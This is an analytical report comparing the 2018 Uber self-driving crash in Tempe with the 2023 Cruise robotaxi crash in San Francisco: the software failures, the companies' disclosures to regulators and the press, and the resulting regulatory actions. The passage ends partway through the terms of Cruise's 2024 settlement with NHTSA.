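# Cruise's Response to Its 2023 San Francisco Crash Compared with Uber's Response to Its 2018 Tempe Crash

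## What happened in the two crashes, and why?

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, started again and dragged her about 20 feet. Both companies' self-driving programs have since ended. Understanding what went wrong on the road helps explain how much the crashes themselves contributed to that, and how much the companies' responses did.

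### The companies and the agencies

Uber, which began as a ride-hailing business in 2009, set up its Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) in 2015 to develop an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate a car without a human. By 2018 the division employed more than 1,000 people, and its Tempe center had 40 modified Volvo XC90 SUVs. Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016. Cruise opened a driverless ride service in the city in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022.

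Uber ATG was still testing its cars in Tempe, and each carried one vehicle operator, an employee in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over when the software made a mistake. Cruise was running a commercial service with nobody at the wheel. The Carnegie Mellon researcher Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that nobody continuously supervised the Cruise car remotely either, although a remote assistance center in Arizona could connect to it.

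The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes. It cannot punish anyone and does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects, oversees recalls and can impose penalties. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. At the time of the Tempe crash in 2018, NHTSA had no such order, and it had only voluntary guidance for automated driving, not a safety standard.

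That left regulation to the states. Arizona required almost nothing of companies whose test cars had a person inside. Uber ATG submitted no application or statement to the state before or during its Tempe tests, according to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). California required a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) to test or deploy autonomous cars, with stricter conditions for cars that had no driver, and separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers in them. Cruise had permission from both agencies.

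### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

The Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was going about 45 mph, the speed limit, in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a spot with street lighting but no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system kept detecting her until impact. The table shows its output, as the NTSB reconstructed it.

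| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
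| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but the bigger problem was that it discarded her earlier positions each time her classification changed. To predict where an object would go, the software combined the object's recent positions with a "goal" that depended on its classification. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of traveling along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and a record of her last few positions would have shown this. Without that record, the software treated her as a new object after each change and predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane.

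Even if the software had correctly labeled the victim a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could project such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Uber ATG had good reason to expect people to cross there or somewhere like it. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its own training course had operators practice with dummies that stepped into the road.

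At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the unknown object. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. It then held back the brakes for one second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed from 43 to 39 mph mostly because it was approaching a right turn at the next intersection.

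### Why the car did not brake

Uber ATG had designed that one-second delay, which it called action suppression. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the rules. An emergency was any situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 g, or a change in braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed (m/s³). In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, or while the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the second began. If the danger remained afterwards, the system braked up to those two limits, but only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed gently. It would not brake at the maximum just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

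Uber ATG's limits let the car increase its braking by only 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to build up to the permitted 7 m/s², and the impact was 1.2 seconds away. Even if full permitted braking had been available at once, stopping from 43.2 mph would have taken about 27 meters, and the car had about 22. Tempe police found that this car on this road could brake at 0.92 g, which shortens the stopping distance to about 21 meters. That would have been just short enough if the brakes had reached full force instantly, but real brakes take a moment to do so. The crash therefore counted as unavoidable partly because of limits that Uber ATG had chosen, and the car was not supposed to brake hard at all when a crash was unavoidable.

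The company's reason was false alarms. An experimental system that brakes hard for hazards that do not exist is dangerous too, and the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a maneuver could be reasonable in a system under development. Its objection was to the combination. Uber ATG held back the brakes, ruled out braking to soften a crash, and relied for everything else on one person's attention. (The company later dropped action suppression.)

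The Volvo also had a factory emergency braking system, sold as City Safety, that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically. It switched off whenever Uber ATG's system was driving. Volvo and Uber ATG said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to choose between competing commands.

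Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. The 20 runs used the car's known position and speed, and varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle based on the video. Each run assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant pace and that the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, City Safety identified her as a collision risk at 50 meters, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 runs because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

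Volvo had an interest in that result, and assuming perfect sensors is generous at night. But an independent test supports it. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, restaged the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB said the standard Volvo might have prevented or at least mitigated the crash, which seems about right.

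### The operator and the company

With City Safety off and the software holding back the brakes, the remaining safeguard was the operator. Her personal phone streamed a television show for all 39 minutes the car was on public roads. The inward-facing camera recorded her looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to log events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

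The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The road looked darker in the camera footage than it was. During a police re-enactment at the same hour, an officer driving the same car could see a person at the edge of the road from 637 feet away.

It would be easy to stop there, with one employee who broke a clear rule. The NTSB did not, because research on automation has long found that people are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse at it as the machine gets better. The name for this is automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A company that relies on human attention as its last safeguard has to plan for that attention to lapse, and Uber ATG had mostly taken away what would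 have helped:

- Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber ATG then gave both jobs to a single operator. It said that the new tablet had made logging simpler and that the change let it put more cars on the road.
- Supervisors could review video from the inward-facing cameras but seldom did, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings.
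- The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, held that job as well.

Uber ATG also had evidence that operators' phone use was a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, even though it checked video only occasionally. It retrained nine of them and dismissed nine.

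The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system", because her personal cell phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber ATG's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency" had contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to the division's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were that Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation had not sufficiently overseen automated vehicle testing.

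That list does not include the software's failure to recognize a pedestrian as a separate item. The NTSB expected an experimental system to make such errors, and it faulted the company for not managing the resulting risk.

### San Francisco: two impacts and a pullover

The usual account of the San Francisco crash comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, rather than from a government reconstruction like the NTSB's of the Tempe crash. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's report with the CPUC, together with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its assignment excluded the company's wider safety systems and culture, which the NTSB did examine at Uber ATG. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), a Stanford center for internet law and policy, the analysis is also heavily redacted, and Exponent is known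 for working with defendants. The timings and speeds are fairly safe to use because they come from the car's own recordings, but the judgments about what was avoidable need more care.

The Cruise car, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with no passengers, was waiting at a red light to enter Fifth Street at about 9:29 p.m. A Nissan with a human driver was stopped in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, facing oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

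The Cruise car had been tracking her for more than half a minute. Its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software checked only whether other road users would cross the car's own path, not whether they might hit each other. The car therefore continued at 17.6 mph while the Nissan carried her forward on its hood and then its roof. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. By then the software was classifying her only intermittently, and the car did not brake until it detected occupied space ahead, 0.25 seconds before impact. It had reached 19.1 mph and hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had, and its left front wheel ran over her.

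The car braked to a halt 1.78 seconds after the impact and stood still for less than 0.1 second. Because of two errors, it then began a pullover maneuver, a programmed move toward the roadside.

The first error concerned where the car had been hit. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly from the location of the impact. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put. The software treated a side collision as less severe, and the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane, out of traffic. To locate the impact, the software used its tracking data from the instant before. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar. The lidar could detect only a raised leg, bent out toward the next lane, so the software placed her at the car's side and chose the response for a side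 collision. The software also misclassified her, but that made no difference here because it responded to every object that was not a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian.

The map also had an error. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had no reason to move even after a side collision. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Exponent called the misread impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. By its account, a correct map might well have kept the car where it was.

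The car dragged the woman about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera the whole time, and the system briefly detected her legs, but it never classified or tracked them. As her body resisted the car's motion, the left rear wheel's rotation fell out of step with the other wheels'. About 5.8 seconds after impact, this mismatch put the car into a "degraded state", a mode for malfunctions in which it was programmed to stop. It came to rest 3 seconds later. Without the mismatch, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

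Koopman suspects that Cruise's car was so ready to pull over partly because of bad publicity about Cruise cars that had stalled and blocked traffic. His guess is plausible. Cruise had programmed the car to clear the lane promptly, and it moved before anyone could check underneath it. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber ATG had programmed its car to wait before acting because the company feared it would brake unnecessarily.

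### Would a human driver have done better?

Exponent found that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from the Cruise car's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Exponent also found that an alert and attentive driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred, and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

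Koopman accepts the finding about the car driving on but objects to judging the initial impact by a human standard. Companies promote automated cars as having better sensors and faster reactions, so it is strange to excuse one by comparing it to a tired human. Exponent's own calculations support his objection. A braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, when the woman landed in the lane, would have avoided contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Yet Exponent's summary says the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened two seconds earlier. It is hard to see how both can be right, and the redactions make the conflict harder to resolve.

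Koopman also examines what the Cruise car did earlier. In the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise take care, and a slower car would have had more room when she came back.

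The dragging is much harder to defend, and Exponent and Koopman agree on that. An operator in the car could have prevented it. The remote staff in Arizona perhaps could have too. They connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over by then.

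## What did each company do and disclose after its crash?

Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars the day after the Tempe crash, while Cruise kept its driverless taxis running for three weeks, until California suspended its permit. The companies also differed in what they told people, but there is much more evidence about Cruise. A public report drew on hundreds of Cruise's internal messages and meeting notes, and almost nothing similar exists for Uber.

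### Uber's first days

On Monday, March 19, 2018, Uber paused testing in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, as Korosec reported in *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident* (2018). The cars stayed off public roads until December. A year earlier, Uber had resumed testing within two days after another driver hit one of its cars in Tempe and flipped it onto its side.

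A spokesperson said Uber was "fully cooperating with local authorities". Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, tweeted about "incredibly sad news out of Arizona", according to Fox Business' *Uber suspends self-driving car tests after fatality in Arizona*. Neither commented on how the crash had happened or who was to blame.

Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle on the Monday after the crash that it would have been "difficult to avoid" for a computer or a human. Citing video from the car, she said Herzberg had come "from the shadows right into the roadway", as relayed in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018). Moir also said that Uber "would likely not be at fault", but she did not rule out charges against the operator, according to MediaPost's *Self-Driving Uber Car Not At Fault, Say Early Police Findings*.

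Moir's department had been investigating for one day. The early account gave the car's speed as 38 mph and the limit as 35 mph, but both figures were too low. The NTSB later contradicted her with its findings about what an attentive operator could have done. Moir told Phoenix New Times that she regretted the "distraction from the tragedy on both sides".

The police, not Uber, released the dashcam video on March 21. Kopytoff reported in *Video of Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident Shows Pedestrian's Final Moments* (2018) that one clip showed the road ahead and another showed the operator looking down until the final seconds. Uber called the footage "disturbing and heartbreaking to watch" and said its cars "remain grounded", according to ABC15. A police chief defended Uber in public, so the company did not have to make the argument itself.

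### What Uber gave investigators, and what it missed

Uber ATG gave the NTSB what the agency called a "comprehensive dataset", which covered preparations in the garage and all 39 minutes on public roads. It included video from inside and outside the car, a record of everything on the operator's tablet and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The investigators compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's modules, and the two matched. The NTSB could not use Volvo's data to confirm what Uber ATG's software had perceived, so it depended on Uber ATG for that information.

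Uber ATG handed over some damaging material, including the second-by-second record of its software failing to recognize Herzberg and the records of operators who had broken the phone rule.

Uber did not follow its own policy, which required a drug test after a crash. The operator's supervisor reached the scene immediately, but neither the supervisor nor any other manager asked her to take one. Uber had not tested her before hiring her either. A police drug recognition expert examined her that night and found no grounds for a blood sample, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor. A test by Uber would probably have found nothing, but it would have given investigators a simple way to check.

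In December 2018, The Information published an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, had sent to the head of Uber ATG, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers on March 13, five days before the crash. Miller warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. He also said that Uber ATG had not properly trained its operators and had kept some who made repeated mistakes.

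Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). That would be about 14 times in one month, whereas Uber ATG's records, as the NTSB summarized them, list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of those, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may also have been counting scrapes during manual driving, which the NTSB's figure excludes.

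Miller wanted a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also urged the division to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety", according to Fortune (2018). The NTSB reached much the same conclusion 20 months later. Miller left Uber the month he sent the email.

It is not clear what the recipients did with his email in those five days, who decided to stop testing, or whether anyone at Uber considered correcting Moir. Uber ATG reviewed its safety practices and commissioned an outside review, but the recommendations the NTSB describes concern software, operations and organization, not communications. Uber's restraint may have come from good judgment or just from cautious legal advice.

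### Cruise on October 3

Most of the detail about Cruise's response comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors jointly hired on October 25, 2023. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise released the report in January 2024.

On the night of the crash, early news stories and the fire department's statement blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. Cruise knew within minutes that the Nissan had hit the woman, because its car had transmitted a 14-second video of that collision. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, wrote, "We are under siege." More than 200 employees passed through an online "war room" that night and the next day, and they concentrated almost entirely on correcting the story.

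At 12:16 a.m. on October 3, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". A press statement followed at 12:53. Quinn Emanuel found that the drafters did not yet know the car had moved again.

But Cruise already had evidence that its car had dragged the pedestrian. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the street and seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car stopped. The Full Video, Cruise's 45-second, nine-camera recording of the whole event, was ready at 2:14 a.m. The system did not alert anyone until the rest of the car's data had uploaded, more than four hours later.

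At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told the war room's chat channel of 77 employees that the car had driven on another one to two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the woman had been under it, Wood replied, "I believe so."

At 6:00 a.m., more than 100 people joined a crisis meeting that discussed the dragging. During the meeting, Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and five other leaders that the car had moved after the collision. Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful", according to the software engineer Luu's notes on the report, which transcribe messages printed there as images. The Full Video reached the channel at 6:28.

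At 6:45 a.m., Cruise's senior leaders discussed whether to correct the press statement and decided not to. One participant told Quinn Emanuel they feared they "would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". An employee described the leaders as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

At 12:40 p.m., engineers showed the leaders a chart of the car's movements and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and West said no because they thought one crash was too little data to justify a shutdown, given the fleet's overall record. Vogt reportedly called it an "edge case". Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, which gives their argument some support. But the engineers had identified a specific behavior that could recur whenever a car hit someone lying close in front of it, and the fleet's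 overall record was weak evidence about that risk.

That evening, Vogt and West disbanded the war room. Some employees wanted a smaller group to keep meeting. The chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, supported the idea, but nobody set one up. On October 27, three days after the suspension in California, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in every market. It later paused supervised and manual driving as well.

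### Who learned what

Cruise was briefing officials while its leaders made these decisions. Its staff planned to play the Full Video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. Wood, an engineer working from home on a poor internet connection, presented it at all four video meetings. The table is based on Quinn Emanuel's account.

| Audience | First briefing | What Cruise said about the dragging | Video shown | Full Video delivered |
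|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's Office | October 3, video call | Nothing | Full Video, with connection problems | No copy requested |
| NHTSA | October 3, 10:30 a.m., video call | Nothing | Full Video, interrupted | October 3, 1:40 p.m. |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol | October 3, 11:30 a.m., partly in person | Nothing | Disputed | October 13 |
| CPUC | October 3, about 12:30 p.m., phone | Nothing | None; Cruise says it offered | October 19 |
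| City transportation, police and fire agencies | October 3, 3:30 p.m., video call | Confirmed it when asked | Full Video, several times, uninterrupted | Shown in the meeting |
| Press | From the night of October 2 | The car "came to a complete stop" | 21-second clip without the dragging | Never |

The video played properly at the meeting with the city agencies. An official asked whether they were really seeing the car move "with the woman underneath it", and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the staff were watching the Full Video for the first time, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

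The CPUC's analyst and Cruise's representative disagree about whether he offered to show her the video. An internal comment from October 10, before the dispute arose, supports his account. The agency formally requested the footage on October 5 and gave Cruise two weeks to respond. Cruise took the full two weeks, and its written answer said that the car had pulled out of the lane but did not mention that the woman was beneath it.

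Cruise was least forthcoming with reporters. Its communications staff repeated the "complete stop" claim well into the afternoon of October 3, hours after senior members of the team knew it was false, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging after hearing about it from Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors. Cruise did not answer the question, and Forbes published Peskin's account the next day. The claim stayed in Cruise's talking points until October 13, when a company lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this". Vogt described the dragging in a blog post on October 24, minutes after the suspension.

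### NHTSA and its three reports

Before the call, NHTSA emailed Cruise to request details of how the car had been controlled "following impact". That request in effect covered the dragging, which Cruise's staff later said NHTSA could have asked about. Cruise's team had prepared an answer. In a planning meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team also discussed where to end the video and chose to play all of it, so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

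On the call, the video repeatedly froze or went blank. At least two participants recalled that Wood once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. Another Cruise lawyer, Andrew Rubenstein, wrote afterwards that the video had cut out "before the vehicle started moving again". He expected questions once NHTSA received the complete video. Cruise sent it that afternoon with no explanation of the dragging.

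NHTSA's Standing General Order also required a written account of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed three:

- **The 1-day report**, filed at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, omitted the pullover maneuver and the dragging. A paralegal who said he knew of neither wrote the draft. Fenrick and the communications director approved it. Edits changed the Nissan "launching" the woman to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding what happened next.
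- **The 10-day report** said there were "no updates". The paralegal had asked colleagues for news of the incident and of the woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only her medical condition, and the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. No lawyer checked the filing.
- **The 30-day report**, filed in early November, finally said that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward". General Motors had pressed for the change, and Bleich ordered it over Rubenstein's objection that a forthcoming recall filing would cover the matter.

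Some employees argued that the order required them to report only the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel rejected that reading, and the words "post-crash details" make it hard to defend. But NHTSA had received the Full Video 57 minutes before the first report, so it seems unlikely that Cruise meant to conceal the dragging from the agency.

### The dispute over the DMV meeting

The California DMV's suspension order stated that the footage shown on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said that Wood had played the Full Video, and several believed that the officials had seen all of it at least once. One employee agreed with the DMV. The meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, but the other employees denied that Wood had shown it.

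Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and found that he had the Full Video and other versions, and that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes. They could not determine which version he had played or whether it ran to the end. Wood said his media player's history listed only the Full Video.

The DMV had asked for nine-camera footage, but Cruise presented a longer video with six camera views. On October 13, an official objected that this was not what they had seen and asked for "the 9 camera view". The remark does not clearly support Cruise, because the 12-second clip linked in the agenda also had nine views, according to Luu's notes.

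Most likely, Wood started the Full Video and it failed before the car moved again, as it had with NHTSA an hour earlier. That would fit both the DMV officials' memory of where the footage ended and Wood's memory of which file he opened. Some Cruise employees suggested instead that shocked officials had looked away. That is possible, but city officials noticed the movement as soon as they had a clear picture, and eight DMV and Highway Patrol officials were watching remotely.

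Cruise's staff agree that nobody told the DMV about the dragging. Two recalled Wood mentioning a "minimal risk condition", the regulatory term for a safe stop, but nobody could have learned from that term that a woman was under the car. Minutes after the meeting, Fenrick messaged Raman that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the ...", but neither of them called the DMV back.

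### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The firm found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had sought to mislead regulators. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions.

The firm's best evidence is that Cruise sent the Full Video to one regulator within hours and showed it to three city agencies, whose staff might well talk to the DMV. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also planned to play the video before any dispute arose. Bleich and Raman said they went into briefings without knowing about the dragging, which suggests disorder more than a scheme.

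The evidence that Cruise intended to deceive regulators includes Fenrick's message, the omissions in the written reports and secondhand accounts of a colleague saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel answered that relief "does not establish intent to deceive in the first instance". That is a fair point about intent at the start of the meeting, but someone could begin a meeting intending to be open, realize that the regulators had missed the most important fact, and then decide to keep quiet. The evidence against this possibility is much weaker than the evidence against a plan to deceive from the start. Cruise later admitted in a criminal settlement that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

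Quinn Emanuel's inquiry had limits. The firm's clients were the companies under scrutiny, and it interviewed none of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. It issued its report before finishing its document review. Only after Cruise's December layoffs did it learn of two remote assistance workers, one of whom had reported seeing the car "already pulling over to the side". One declined an interview and the other did not reply, so the firm could not ask them what they had seen or passed on that night.

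In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that the Quinn report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those of its parent company, General Motors. The report credits General Motors with urging the correction to the 30-day report but includes no names or messages from those exchanges.

Smith mainly criticizes how Cruise dealt with the press. He argues that Cruise misled the public, that this became intentional at some point, and that Quinn Emanuel documented it in detail but softened its conclusion. The record supports him, since no bad connection interfered with the press statement and the leaders who chose not to correct it knew about the dragging. Cruise's communications chief, Aaron McLear, defended the decision by saying that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but Smith points out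 that it had already given the press a statement.

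## What did regulators, prosecutors and civil claimants do?

Cruise owed regulators an accurate account of its crash, even if it was right that it owed reporters nothing. Arizona law had required very little of Uber ATG, and this legal difference shaped much of what followed. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the vehicle operator but not the company, whereas after the San Francisco crash, prosecutors charged Cruise and announced no charges against its employees.

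### The law each company faced

Arizona had not required Uber ATG to submit an application or safety plan, so no one could accuse the company of making false statements in one. Uber also did not have to report the crash to NHTSA, which did not issue its Standing General Order requiring such reports until 2021.

Uber ATG could still have committed a crime by lying. Federal law already prohibited falsifying records to influence a federal investigation, which would have covered doctored data sent to the NTSB. But no rule required the company to provide a written account of the crash on its own initiative, and omissions are much harder to punish without such a requirement.

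California's DMV could suspend Cruise's permit if the company misrepresented "any information related to safety" of its technology. The federal Standing General Order required Cruise to report certain crashes, and to update a report the following month if it received materially new information. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, a company that violates the federal reporting rules is liable for civil penalties, and each day counts as a separate violation. Falsifying a report to influence an investigation is a crime.

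### What regulators did about Uber

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing on March 26, 2018, eight days after the crash. He had no testing permit to revoke, and he based the decision on his expectation that companies would put public safety first. Uber had stopped testing a week earlier, so the order mainly meant that the company could no longer decide for itself whether to restart in Arizona.

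Uber let its California permit for testing with an operator in the car expire on March 31, 2018. The California DMV told Uber that any new application would have to address the findings from Arizona, and it granted a new permit in February 2020. No California regulator ruled that Uber had done anything wrong in connection with the Tempe crash.

The NTSB could only recommend changes. In its letters of December 11, 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked for these:

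- NHTSA should require every company testing automated driving systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. It should then evaluate those assessments continuously, including how each company monitored its operators' attention.
- Arizona should require an application before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review it before granting a permit.
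- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing agencies, should tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.
- Uber ATG should finish putting in place a safety management system, meaning a formal process for finding and controlling risks.

The NTSB's recommendations after the Tempe crash were mostly about what a company should have to show before it tests. In 2021, NHTSA instead required companies to report crashes, under its Standing General Order. The order would not have made Uber ATG explain in advance how it planned to keep a lone operator attentive, but it created the reporting duty that Cruise later failed to meet.

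### What regulators did about Cruise

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless deployment and driverless testing. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit gave two grounds. The first was that the cars were not safe for the public, because a car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" to such incidents. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the pullover maneuver at the October 3 meeting.

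To suspend the driverless testing permit, the DMV relied on a rule about acts or omissions that make testing an unreasonable risk to the public. It left a third permit in place, so Cruise could still test with a safety driver, as Uber ATG had been doing in Tempe (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

It is unclear whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise if the company had been candid from the start. The DMV's first ground for the suspension did not depend on anything Cruise had told the agency, and the regulations allowed a suspension on that ground alone. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in the report that Cruise released, called the suspension "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound". But the firm had not examined whether the cars were safe, so it could not rule out a suspension for the dragging itself. The DMV suspended Cruise 11 days after receiving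 the complete footage on October 13. The delay could mean that the dragging alone did not seem urgent, or just that officials needed time to investigate.

NHTSA had opened its own investigation on October 16, eight days before the suspension, into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It was responding to two crash reports filed under the Standing General Order and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

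On November 7, Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless vehicles. The software could make a car pull over when it shouldn't after hitting someone low on the ground, a defect Cruise's engineers had raised on October 3. Cruise told NHTSA that a car with the new software would have remained stationary after the October 2 collision.

NHTSA closed the investigation on January 14, 2025. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by its defects office, Cruise had identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the collision. NHTSA closed the case because the recall addressed what the cars did after a collision and because Cruise had ceased operating. It did so without determining whether the cars had been careful enough before collisions, the question it had set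 out to investigate.

The penalty for Cruise's reports came separately. On September 26, 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed its first two reports and had left it out of both. The company also had to:

- submit a plan for improving its crash reporting;
- report every 90 days on where and how its cars operated, its software updates, its traffic violations and its safety benchmarks;
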